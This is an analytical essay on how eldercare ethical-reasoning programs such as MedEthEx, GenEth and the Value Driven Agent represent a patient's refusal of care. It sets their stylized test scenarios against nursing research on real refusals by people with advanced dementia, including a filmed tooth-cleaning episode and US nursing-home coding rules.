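# Test Scenarios and Real Refusals of Care: How Well Eldercare Ethical Reasoners Are Evaluated

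## Refusals of care and robots that reason about them

An ethical reasoner is a program that ranks or selects a robot's actions by ethical considerations, such as a person's autonomy and the harm an action might do. Researchers have written these programs for eldercare since the mid-2000s, and have repeatedly returned to the problem of what a robot should do when an older person declines its help. They have mostly built and tested the programs with stylized scenarios, which are short invented cases where the facts, the options and the size of the harm are fixed in advance. Real refusals happen daily in care homes, where nursing researchers have watched, filmed and counted them.

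### A medicine and a toothbrush

Much of this work uses a test case from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. Hooker and Kim (2018) describe it in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* before criticising it. A doctor has prescribed a medicine for a particular time of day, which has the small benefit of making the patient more comfortable. When the system reminds the patient, the patient doesn't want to take the medicine then. The system can either notify an overseer of the refusal or not. The Andersons take "don't notify" to be correct, on the authority of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They give each option a few integer scores so that a program can learn from the example.

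The other refusal comes from *Nurturing Attentiveness* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2024), which reports on 26 filmed sessions of personal care (hands-on help with washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet or mouth care) with people who had advanced dementia, in four care homes and five family homes in the East of England. In one recording, a family carer tries to get a woman she calls "Mum" to clean her teeth. The woman's speech is impaired. Before any brushing starts, she says "be quickly then" and "just give it to me", which sounds like grudging agreement, but she also lets go of the toothbrush twice and twice says "I don't want to". The carer reassures her, guides her hand, tells her it will be quick, and keeps trying. The woman briefly holds the brush and opens her mouth, then becomes very angry and shouts "don't do it". After two minutes she walks out with her teeth uncleaned.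 This was in a family home, but Backhouse and colleagues found the same features in their care-home recordings.

| | The comfort medicine | The tooth cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| What the person declines | A medicine, at one time of day | A brush in her mouth, partly in someone else's hand |
| How the refusal appears | One clear answer | Words, gestures and anger, mixed with signs of going along |
| Competence | The authors assume it | In doubt |
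| Harm from going without | None, by stipulation | Nobody has stated it |
| The carer's part | A reminder | Reassurance, hurry and persistence |
| Options | Notify or don't notify | Continue, pause, hand over the brush, change the approach, stop, try later |
| Right answer | The authors supply it | Nobody supplies it |

Neither refusal is typical. The Andersons vary the stakes across a set of medication cases, and the comfort medicine is the mildest. Backhouse and colleagues chose tooth cleaning because it was the most intrusive activity they filmed, and they report that contentious stretches were uncommon. In one of their care-home recordings, a resident responds to the toothbrush with "oh dear", gets some reassurance and brushes her own teeth.

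Even milder examples would differ in how much is known beforehand. The program is given everything that bears on the medicine decision before it runs, whereas the carer with the toothbrush has to work out, while acting, whether she is facing a refusal at all. Backhouse and colleagues suggest that her pressing on may have produced the mixed signals she was trying to read.

### Care homes, capacity and dissent

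Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, describe a common path for people with dementia: relatives help first, paid carers come in as needs grow, and the person may eventually move into a care home. Refusals can contribute to that move. Care homes in England provide accommodation, meals and round-the-clock help with personal care, and some also have qualified nurses on the staff. The nine residents in the filming study were aged 79 to 99.

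Advanced dementia brings severe memory loss, difficulty with movement, speech and recognition, and often incontinence. A person at this stage needs hands-on help several times a day. In *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, a critique of a widely used training video on bathing, Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) point out that a bather must recognise familiar objects, carry out movements in order and keep their balance. Dementia can damage each of these abilities, and bathing may then set off fear or defensive aggression.

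Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022), in *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, surveyed 130 pairs of carers and people with advanced dementia in the UK. They found that people who were less independent in daily activities tended to show more refusal behaviours. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show whether one causes the other, but it suggests that refusals of personal care are concentrated among people very unlike the patient in the medicine case, whom the Andersons assume to be "adult and competent".

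Competence here means decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A resident may be able to choose between two cardigans but not to weigh up an operation, or may be able to make a decision in the morning but not by evening. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also treats capacity as specific to the decision and the time. Carers must presume that a person has capacity unless they can establish that the person lacks it for the decision in hand, and an unwise choice doesn't establish that. If the person lacks capacity, carers must act in the person's best interests, which includes considering their past and present wishes and feelings. Carers must also consider whether a less restrictive course would work.

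In this setting, consent is agreement by someone who has capacity and knows what they are agreeing to. A person without capacity can still assent by showing willingness, or dissent by showing unwillingness. In the filming study, the carers consented in writing. For people with dementia who lacked capacity, relatives or close friends advised on whether the person would have wanted to take part, and the researcher still sought the person's own permission or assent before each recording. In ordinary care, carers don't follow such a procedure each time they brush someone's teeth; they infer assent from an open mouth, sometimes wrongly.

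Carers don't have to follow dissent from a person who lacks capacity as they would a competent refusal, but they do need a stronger justification for going ahead. Morris and colleagues collect the rules. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, expects any restrictive intervention to use the least restrictive means for the shortest time. Australian rules of 2024 and 2025 allow restrictive measures only as a last resort, and the Canadian Nurses Association's code of ethics also asks for the least restrictive measures possible. In practice, staff may do less. A home-care nurse in *Autonomy conquers all*, a study of resistance among people with dementia living at home, described a woman who did not shower for months before the nurses were allowed to assist her. The nurse explained that they could not carry her into the shower, and that sometimes care "just has to be as good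 as it gets".

### Three duties and what autonomy covers

Most eldercare reasoners weigh three duties: to respect the person's autonomy, to do good (beneficence) and to avoid harm (nonmaleficence). The Andersons took them from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Its fourth principle, justice, matters little in a case with only one patient. In *MedEthEx*, the Andersons and a colleague present an early program of theirs, which advised health workers facing dilemmas, as an implementation of that textbook. Later programs applied the same duties in robots.

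All three are prima facie duties, a concept the philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) defines such a duty as one that binds unless one or more other duties override it. For example, people should generally keep their promises, but they should break a trivial promise if doing so would prevent serious harm. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty takes priority and relied on the considered judgement of thoughtful people in each case. The Andersons aim to supply the missing rule by having a program generalise from cases on which ethicists agree.

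The duties apply fairly directly to the medicine robot, as the Andersons explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. The medicine may bring a benefit, going without it may do harm, and the robot can violate autonomy by reminding the patient too often or notifying the overseer too soon. With a comfort medicine there is no harm to prevent, so autonomy outweighs the small benefit. The toothbrush case is harder to classify. Clean teeth are a benefit, and neglecting them can cause harm. But the care was also distressing the woman, so the duty to avoid harm gives reasons both to continue and to stop.

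Autonomy causes even more trouble because the word covers both a right and an ability. *Nudging in the nursing home* (Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues, 2024) is based on observations of and interviews with staff in three Norwegian nursing homes. It describes autonomy as a right to make one's own decisions, and sometimes as the capacity for rational and critical reflection. In the account it draws on, an autonomous choice must also come from the person's deeper values, not result from manipulation, and be one the person could justify in hindsight. Few people with advanced dementia could meet that last condition for any choice, including the choice to accept care. The paper also distinguishes hard paternalism, which goes against a person's explicit wishes, from soft paternalism, where the choice was not autonomous to begin with. Overruling "I don't want to" could be either, depending on how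 much ability one thinks an autonomous refusal requires.

Hooker and Kim reach a stricter result by a different argument. In their theory, an action is behaviour that the agent has reasons for, so interfering with behaviour that lacks any coherent rationale does not violate autonomy. They are writing about pedestrians and bicycle thieves, not dementia, but if the theory were applied in a care home, a refusal would carry no weight as a matter of autonomy whenever the resident had no coherent reason for it. That seems wrong, since a person who can't state a reason may still have one, such as a sore gum. Morris and colleagues take refusals more seriously, and ask why nurses treat refusals of bathing as a clinical problem instead of "a meaningful expression of agency and distress". However, their reading leaves open what a carer should do about a resident whose wet clothes are burning her skin.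 A reasoner that includes a duty to respect autonomy has to take some position in this dispute, but the comfort-medicine case can be resolved without one.

### What care robots do now

Ethical reasoners have run on robots, mainly in demonstrations. The Andersons programmed Nao, a small humanoid, to find a patient, bring medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer when necessary. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version that ran in simulation and on a physical robot.

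The robots that older people actually live with are mostly companions. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen and uses large language models to talk to its user. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the company, report in *Building a companion* that ElliQ can keep track of medicines, notify a caregiver if the user is unwell and offer to set up a call. Washington State began paying for it in 2026 through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The company designed it for people who live alone in their own homes. Soft robotic animals, such as the seal PARO, are meant to calm people with dementia, often in shared care settings.

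Care homes have also tried humanoids. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential aged care. These robots can offer companionship, help with daily life and therapeutic training, but social robots at that date could not provide care without staff to facilitate it. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications from a search in early 2023. They separate socially assistive robots, such as Pepper, a humanoid that has led exercises and told stories in care facilities, from physically assistive robots, which fetch, carry and help with lifting. They do not include washing, dressing or mouth care among the physical tasks they describe. Japan already subsidises care facilities that buy robots.

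Some of this work already involves refusals. ElliQ suggests activities that its user can decline, and it presents a caregiver's goal as a proposal, promoting it only once the user agrees. Medication instructions, however, can be set by health professionals if the user connects ElliQ to them. A refused dose is therefore where a current product comes closest to the Andersons' test case. Refusals may also arise at mealtimes. The 2025 review by Backhouse and colleagues includes a project that designed a social robot for people with dementia who have disruptive eating behaviours, although its designers interviewed and surveyed only caregivers.

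Even a refused medicine raises more questions on a ward or in a care home than in the stylized scenario. An NHS Scotland procedure for mental health wards has staff assess how urgent the dose is and then ask why the patient refused. They consider whether there was an adverse effect, whether the medicine is still needed or was the wrong one, and whether illness or a cognitive problem could lie behind the refusal. The Andersons' patient gives no reason, and the program has no way to ask for one. Guidance for UK care homes from PrescQIPP, a body that advises the NHS on prescribing, is closer to the notify option. It tells staff to inform the prescriber of an ongoing refusal, but says the resident should agree to this. In the Andersons' case, by contrast, notifying the overseer is a way of overriding the patient.

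The Andersons do not claim that their programs could manage a struggle over a toothbrush. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) count medication reminding among the less ethically sensitive domains, and they hold that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That limit is sensible, but a robot can respect it only if it can tell which kind of refusal it has met, and a test made up of cases on which ethicists agree does not examine that ability. The wider issue is external validity, the extent to which a test result holds in the setting the test stands for. A program's right answer about the comfort medicine may not be evidence of how it would handle the woman who said "I don't want to", opened her mouth, and then walked out.

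## How eldercare reasoners represent a refusal

Between the mid-2000s and 2018, the Andersons built a series of programs that turn a refusal into short lists of whole numbers and then compare the lists. The programs predate the large language models in products like ElliQ, but the Andersons published the numbers, so readers can check by hand how the programs handle a refusal.

### MedEthEx and its duty scores

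The Andersons started with utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that applied Jeremy Bentham's version of the theory. For each person affected, the user entered how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be (from 2 to -2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. The team later switched to Ross's prima facie duties because utilitarianism can permit violating one person's rights whenever doing so gives a higher total.

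Their next program, MedEthEx, gave advice on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended. The professional can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. The program needed three duty scores for each option and represented the option only by those scores, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. A duty score is an integer that measures how far an action satisfies a duty (positive) or violates it (negative). On nonmaleficence, -2 means that the option will probably cause severe harm that could have been prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence has a similar scale for the patient's quality of life.

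On the autonomy scale, trying again always scores -1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous only if the person making it understands enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

Those criteria cover much of what happened in the toothbrush recording. The woman may not have understood what the brush was for, her mouth may have hurt, and her carer was pressing her. Each of these would produce the same +1, so a carer couldn't tell from the score whether to explain again, look for a sore gum or back off.

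MedEthEx learned from four cases. The right answers came from Buchanan and Brock's book and from the project's own ethicist.

| The refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | (2, 2, -1) | (-2, -2, 2) | Accept |
| A medicine that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | (0, 1, -1) | (0, -1, 1) | Accept |
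| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, by a patient who denies having cancer | (1, 1, -1) | (-1, -1, 1) | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | (0, 2, -1) | (0, -2, 1) | Try again |

A case, in the Andersons' sense, is the difference between two such lists: the scores of the better option minus those of the worse one. The antibiotic case comes to (-4, -4, 3). Reversing the subtraction gives an example of a wrong answer. The program then looks for sets of lower bounds that the right answers meet and the wrong ones don't, and it found four:

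- (-4, -4, 3)
- (-1, -3, -1)
- (1, -4, -2)
- (-4, 3, -2)

The principle consists of these four sets of bounds. One option is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all three bounds in at least one set. Because -4 is the lowest difference possible, a bound of -4 excludes nothing. Under the top set, a three-point advantage on autonomy is therefore enough, whatever happens to the patient, and only accepting a fully autonomous refusal earns three points. In Anderson and colleagues' summary, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The principle also gave the answers they wanted in the other 14 cases that this dilemma allows.

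Adding up the duties with a fixed weight for each cannot reproduce the training cases, because no set of positive weights fits both the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case. In the chemotherapy case the difference is (2, 2, -2), so nonmaleficence and beneficence together must weigh more than autonomy. In the antibiotic case it is (-4, -4, 3), so three times the weight of autonomy must exceed four times the combined weight of the other two.

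The chemotherapy case also shows that MedEthEx's advice can depend heavily on a judgement somebody makes before the program runs. If the professional judged this patient's refusal to be fully autonomous, the autonomy score for accepting it would rise from 1 to 2 and the difference in favour of accepting would be (-2, -2, 3). The advice would then switch from "try again" to "accept", even though the illness, the treatment and the months of life at stake were unchanged. MedEthEx takes this judgement as an input, although it is the one carers find hardest to make for a person with advanced dementia.

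### The comfort medicine in numbers

The Andersons then applied the same principle in EthEl, a medicine-reminding program in which notifying the overseer replaced trying again. A version ran on the Nao robot. In their 2015 paper, they list what the overseer entered: when the dose was due, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable), how many hours until that harm would occur, the most good the dose could do, and how many hours until that good was lost. The program raised or lowered the duty scores as the hours passed, so a robot could accept a refusal at noon and report it at four. The program had a narrow range of choices, which the Andersons described in Scientific American as whether and when to keep reminding the patient, or to accept the patient's decision.

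Hooker and Kim write out the comfort-medicine case as follows:

- Notify: (0, 1, -2)
- Don't notify: (0, -1, 2)

Both options score zero for harm because neither does any. Notifying gains the small benefit but violates autonomy, while not notifying forgoes the benefit but respects autonomy. Subtracting the scores for "notify" from those for "don't notify" gives (0, -2, 4). This difference meets two of MedEthEx's four sets of bounds and the opposite difference, (0, 2, -4), meets none, so "don't notify" is the preferred option, as the Andersons intended. Neither paper includes this test against the bounds.

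Here, sending a message to an overseer scores -2 for autonomy. MedEthEx scored a second attempt at persuasion at -1 and left -2 off its autonomy scale because its dilemma never went as far as forcing a treatment on anyone.

Hooker and Kim object that notifying need not violate autonomy. In their theory, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with an action plan, meaning a course of action together with the reasons for it. The patient may well prefer that the overseer not find out, but that preference isn't an action plan, and the message doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification of the Andersons' view in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only those two authors' expert opinion. Since the medicine does some good, Hooker and Kim assume that notifying has the higher expected utility. Their principles therefore point towards notifying,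 the opposite of the Andersons' answer.

They allow that notifying might interfere with a plan if missing a dose made the patient lose a privilege he planned to use. Even then, notifying would not violate his autonomy if he had agreed to the arrangement on entering the institution, understood it, and had a realistic alternative.

In the Andersons' notation, this objection replaces both autonomy scores with 0, so "notify" becomes (0, 1, 0) and "don't notify" becomes (0, -1, 0). Subtracting one option's scores from the other's gives (0, 2, 0) or (0, -2, 0), depending on the order, and both meet the bounds (-1, -3, -1). MedEthEx's principle would therefore rank each option above the other, so it could not choose between them. MedEthEx's training included no case like this, because autonomy was always at stake in the dilemma it was trained on.

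Hooker and Kim are right that nothing in the scenario explains the -2, but their own definition seems too narrow. A resident can reasonably care who knows about her health, and a nurse may come and press her once the message arrives. The PrescQIPP guidance treats disclosure as needing the resident's consent even when no privilege is at risk. How bad it is to notify the overseer probably depends on what the overseer does next, which the scenario leaves out.

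They also doubt that a fixed scale could protect anyone once more people are involved. Their example is a company that gets a manager jailed on false testimony to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, autonomy has to score -10,001 to save her, whereas -2 would be enough with one shareholder. The medicine case does not have this problem because it involves only one patient. A care home might, since other residents wait while staff deal with one resident's refusal.

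### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds up its duties and scale in a dialogue with an ethicist, whereas MedEthEx had both from the start. The ethicist names the ethically relevant features of a case, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and rates the degree of each in an action as an integer. Each feature carries a duty to maximise or minimise it. If the duty is to minimise, the duty score is the feature's degree with the sign reversed, so an action with a harm of 2 scores -2 on avoiding harm.

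The published example asks when a car should take control from its driver. It runs like this:

1. The ethicist enters a case in which there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. On preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, taking control scores (1, -1, -1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, -1, 1). Leaving the driver alone is right, so the case is (0, 0, 2) and its reverse is (0, 0, -2).
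2. GenEth begins with the bounds (-2, -2, -2). Every possible difference meets these, so at this stage every action counts as preferable to every other.
3. The program raises the bounds until the reversed case no longer meets them. Raising the autonomy bound to -1 is enough.
4. The ethicist enters another case, in which the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is right, and the difference is (0, 2, -2). No single set of bounds can admit both right answers and keep out both wrong ones, so GenEth adds another set. The principle is now (-2, -1, -1) or (-2, 1, -2).

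The process continues until the principle accepts every right answer entered so far and no wrong ones. The technique is inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. The Andersons chose it partly because it works with few examples, and ethicists agree on few cases. It also lets anyone trace a decision to the bounds that produced it, and those bounds to the cases behind them.

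GenEth expands its vocabulary when two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives them different answers. Something must distinguish the cases, so GenEth adds either a new feature or a wider range of degrees for an existing one. In the car example, a case about a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger added two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Another case, with a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind, widened the range of two scores.

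The same procedure could help GenEth represent a refusal in more detail. An ethicist might enter two residents with identical scores and judge that a carer may keep encouraging the hesitant one but should stop with the frightened one. GenEth would then need a new feature, presumably distress, to distinguish them. But someone has to think of entering such a pair, and until then the principle will often produce an answer anyway, because the learning method assumes that a region of possible cases is safe if it has no known counterexample. Anderson and colleagues admitted in the MedEthEx paper that this region can be "somewhat speculative". The Andersons checked GenEth's principles with an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's choices in written dilemmas with those of ethicists.

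### The Value Driven Agent and a refused dose

The last program in the series controls a robot's behaviour from moment to moment. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) formalize how it works in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, using numbers from Anderson and colleagues' article on the robot's simulated and physical versions.

The agent represents its situation as ten yes/no perceptions: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned, and ignored warning. Its six actions are to charge its battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, and "seek task", which means waiting for something to do again. The seven duties that apply to each action are to honour commitments,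 stay ready for use, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility.

The robot's sensors and some initial input determine the ten perceptions. A decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests, turns them into a table of duty scores. The team derived the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. A principle made of ten sets of bounds then ranks the six actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one.

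Liao and colleagues work through a situation in which it is time for medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The other six perceptions are "no". The table below leaves out non-interaction and immobility, where every action scores 0.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Minimise harm | Good to patient | Autonomy | Published rank | Rank with every harm score at 0 |
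|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 4 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | -2 | 2 | 5 |
| Seek task | 0 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Engage | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Remind | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

"Warn" ranks above "notify" because their scores differ only on autonomy, where warning does less damage. The comparison with "seek task" matters more, because "seek task" means leaving the patient alone. Across the seven duties, in order, "warn" minus "seek task" is (0, 1, 2, -2, 0, -1, 0). This difference meets the seventh of the ten sets of bounds, (-1, -4, 1, -2, -4, -4, 0), and the opposite difference meets none, so "warn" ranks higher. By the same seventh set, "warn" also ranks above charging, engaging and reminding.

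That seventh set requires an advantage of only one point on harm, and its autonomy bound is -4, the lowest possible, so an action that does at least one point better on harm meets both bounds however much autonomy is lost. MedEthEx let a fully autonomous refusal stand even when the patient would probably die. The Value Driven Agent has no perception for whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and in this situation the only effect of the duty to respect autonomy is that the robot warns before it notifies.

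Liao and colleagues give no ranking for a medicine that does no harm when missed, such as the comfort medicine. The last column of the table is a new calculation that sets all six harm scores to 0, keeps the other scores the same, and applies the ten published sets of bounds again. "Seek task" minus "warn" is now (0, -1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0), and "warn" minus "seek task" is (0, 1, 0, -2, 0, -1, 0).

| Set | Bounds | Does "seek task" beat "warn"? | Does "warn" beat "seek task"? |
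|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (-1, -4, -4, -2, -4, -4, 2) | No, needs 2 on immobility | No, same reason |
| 2 | (-1, -4, -4, -2, 0, 0, 1) | No, needs 1 on immobility | No, same reason |
| 3 | (0, -3, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | No, too low on good and autonomy |
| 4 | (0, -3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | No, too low on good and autonomy |
| 5 | (0, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | No, too low on good and autonomy |
| 6 | (0, -3, 0, -1, 1, -1, 0) | No, needs 1 on non-interaction | No, same reason |
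| 7 | (-1, -4, 1, -2, -4, -4, 0) | No, needs 1 on harm | No, same reason |
| 8 | (1, -3, 0, -2, -4, -4, 0) | No, needs 1 on commitments | No, same reason |
| 9 | (0, 3, 0, -2, 0, 0, 0) | No, needs 3 on readiness | No, same reason |
| 10 | (-1, -4, 1, -1, -4, -4, -1) | No, needs 1 on harm | No, same reason |

"Seek task" also beats the other four actions, and none of them beats it. So the robot leaves the patient alone, which agrees with the Andersons' verdict on the comfort medicine. Warning drops from first place to fourth, and notifying drops from second to fifth.

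The agent can't make this switch itself. Its table of scores depends only on the ten perceptions, and none of them records what the medicine is for or what missing it would do. A refused comfort medicine and a refused heart medicine would therefore produce the same ten perceptions, the same scores and the same warning. The overseer gave the earlier Nao prototype the size of the harm, but this agent doesn't receive that information. Its designers could add a perception for harm, and Liao and colleagues expect the list of perceptions to grow as the agent becomes more sophisticated.

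Harm scores of zero do occur in the program. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, includes a table in which every harm score is 0 and "remind" ranks first. Reminding scores 1 on honouring commitments, and every other action scores -1. The published bounds also put reminding first, because its two-point lead satisfies the eighth set of bounds.

Liao and colleagues allow for the possibility that perceptions may be wrong by adding rules for conflicts between them. In their example, a robot's sensors report both a low battery and a full one. One rule says that a low battery can't be full. Another says that a full battery can't be low, provided that the battery is working normally. Since the battery is known to be abnormal, the second rule fails and the robot concludes that its charge is low. In the same example, the robot treats "refused medication" as a fact.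 Someone could write similar rules for a person who says no and then opens her mouth, but the published agent has no rules for questioning a refusal.

### What people settle beforehand

Each program works on a refusal that people have already interpreted, though they interpret it at different points.

| | MedEthEx | Nao medicine reminder | Value Driven Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a refusal has happened | Part of the definition of the dilemma | The patient declines or disregards a reminder | A yes/no perception |
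| How much harm it does | The user's answers about the case | The overseer's entries | Scores from a tree built on the ethicist's examples |
| Whether it is autonomous | The user's judgement | No separate entry | No separate perception |
| The options | Try again or accept | Remind or wait, notify or don't | Six actions |

Ethicists also supplied the verdicts on the training cases. The designers chose the actions available to the programs, and none of the programs can try a different approach to the task, find out why the person refused, or offer part of the help.

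In the GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson respond to the objection that lists of integers are too crude for ethics. They address two weaknesses that the computer scientist Ross Quinlan identified in this kind of representation: it describes everything by a fixed set of attributes, and its rules can refer only to those attributes. They reply that GenEth's set isn't fixed, because features and their ranges expand as new cases require, and they see no need for more complex rules. They call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without being features themselves, and think they belong in the components that supply the scores, not in the principle. However, they suggest that a clause of the principle might carry a probability reflecting, for example, how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases behind it.

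The reply works reasonably well for time. In the 2015 paper's hypothetical example, EthEl is in an assisted living facility and reminds a resident about a comfort medicine while he is talking to someone. He says he'll take it later, and the robot accepts that. By the next reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem, gets no sign of agreement and fetches a nurse. The principle can stay the same throughout because the scores change as the hours pass.

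Probability is harder to handle outside the principle. If a robot assigns equal probability to a resident refusing and merely hesitating, some component has to turn that uncertainty into a whole number. An even chance of a serious violation of autonomy and a certain minor one might both be scored -1. The bounds would then treat them alike, although the ethicists who judged the training cases never considered an uncertain refusal. Often the sensible response is to find out more, by pausing or by handing the resident the toothbrush to see what she does with it, but better scoring can't lead the robot to do either unless that action is on its list.

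Medication has remained a popular example outside the Andersons' work. Wilson, at Tufts University, identified managing medication as an important and often stressful task that a robot could help older people with at home. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes dispensing medicine to a patient who hasn't asked for it as a decision that a carebot must get right. Neither source describes a reasoner built in 2025 or 2026, so they don't show that current systems still rely on the Andersons' case. ElliQ's users may refuse a dose, but that isn't evidence that ElliQ weighs autonomy against harm when they do.

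## What observers record when a resident refuses care

The Andersons' programs start after somebody has decided that a patient is refusing. Nursing researchers observe behavior, such as a person turning her head or gripping the bed rail, and have to define refusal before they can count it. They use different definitions and report different figures.

### Behaviour and its names

Backhouse and colleagues coded their films of personal care with a 13-item scale of resistiveness to care, the nursing research term for behaviour that opposes a carer's efforts. The items are turning away, pulling away, pushing away, pulling and pushing, grabbing an object, grabbing a person, holding the limbs tight against the body, hitting or kicking, saying no, crying, threatening, screaming or yelling, and clenching the mouth. Observers rate each behaviour's duration and intensity. They don't have to decide why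 it happened, so a clenched mouth can score the same whether the person has toothache, dislikes the toothpaste or doesn't recognise the brush.

Other researchers call such behaviour rejection of care, care-resistant behaviour or refusal, and they disagree about which term to use. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, point out that "refusal" implies a deliberate act, whereas some researchers define the behaviour as meaningful communication that the care provokes. A person who doesn't understand what the carer is trying to do may be refusing on purpose or may just be reacting.

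*Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* (Morris, McCloskey and Bulman, 2022) describes another name, from the tradition of person-centred care, which treats hitting, swearing and biting as "responsive behaviours" that express an unmet need. The term encourages staff to look for a cause, but it can also hide a resident's decision, because someone who doesn't want a bath today may have no unmet need.

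How a scale categorizes refusals also affects the data. In *REJECTION OF CARE IN PERSONS WITH DEMENTIA*, Regier, Choi and Gitlin (2019) examined a standard symptom scale that counts rejection of care as agitation. In data from 250 people with dementia, the scale's agitation items split into four clusters: rejection of care, restlessness, trying to leave, and hiding or hoarding things. A program trained on total agitation scores could confuse a resident who pushes a flannel away with one who keeps trying the front door.

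### What a "no" can mean

The same behaviour can reflect a considered choice or only appear to. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* raises the possibility that someone who refuses care has not understood the question. Backhouse and colleagues add in their 2025 review that the person may not recognise the carer. In that case, the person may be refusing that particular carer and might respond differently to someone familiar.

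A refusal can also mean "not now". In the interviews by Backhouse and colleagues, a care assistant remembered a man in wet clothes who would not have let staff change him "without extreme violence". They left him, and "later it was fine". A daughter had learned to get her mother ready for bed before her mother dozed off in the evening, because her mother woke not knowing where she was and shouted. Neither story is evidence that the person objected to clean clothes as such.

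American nursing homes have a formal procedure for distinguishing a resident's choice to refuse care from a problem. Staff complete a standard assessment, the Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0, and the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes its manual. According to ResDAC's *E0800 Rejection of Care*, item E0800 records how often the resident rejected evaluation or care "necessary to achieve the resident's goals for health and well-being". The code is 0 for no such behaviour in the past seven days, 1 for one to three days, 2 for four to six days and 3 for every day.

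A refusal that fits the resident's own preferences doesn't count. CMS's *RAI Version 3.0 Manual* (2024) has staff check the medical record and consult colleagues from every shift to find out whether the resident has already made an informed choice. If that doesn't settle it, they ask the resident directly whether the behaviour is a refusal, and then ask about reasons and goals. They turn to the family if the resident can't or won't answer. The manual also includes worked examples:

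| What the resident does | What staff know | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Declines physiotherapy after hip surgery | Heart failure makes walking intolerable; the resident doesn't expect to walk again, and the doctor's prognosis is poor | 0 |
| Declines physiotherapy after hip surgery, on four days | The resident wants to walk again but is afraid of falling | 2 |
| Sleeps in urine-soaked clothes, on two days | The resident used to be fastidious and has care goals that include hygiene and healthy skin | 1 |
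| Spits out an antibiotic for pneumonia, on four days | An advance directive accepts antibiotics for life-threatening infections | 2 |
| Skips one supper because the food causes diarrhoea | The resident wants to stay well nourished but finds the diarrhoea more distressing than losing weight | 1 |

The residents in the first two rows refuse the same treatment after the same operation but differ in what they want. In the antibiotic example, the resident's earlier wishes count against refusing, which reverses MedEthEx's case of a religious refusal.

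CMS also tells staff that preferences "do not have to appear logical or rational to the clinician". That is more generous than Hooker and Kim's theory, which requires a coherent rationale. Oddly, though, CMS's own rule still treats the skipped supper as a potential behavioural problem because it conflicts with a stated goal. The resident knows the risk and has weighed two unpleasant outcomes before choosing one, which looks a lot like a considered choice.

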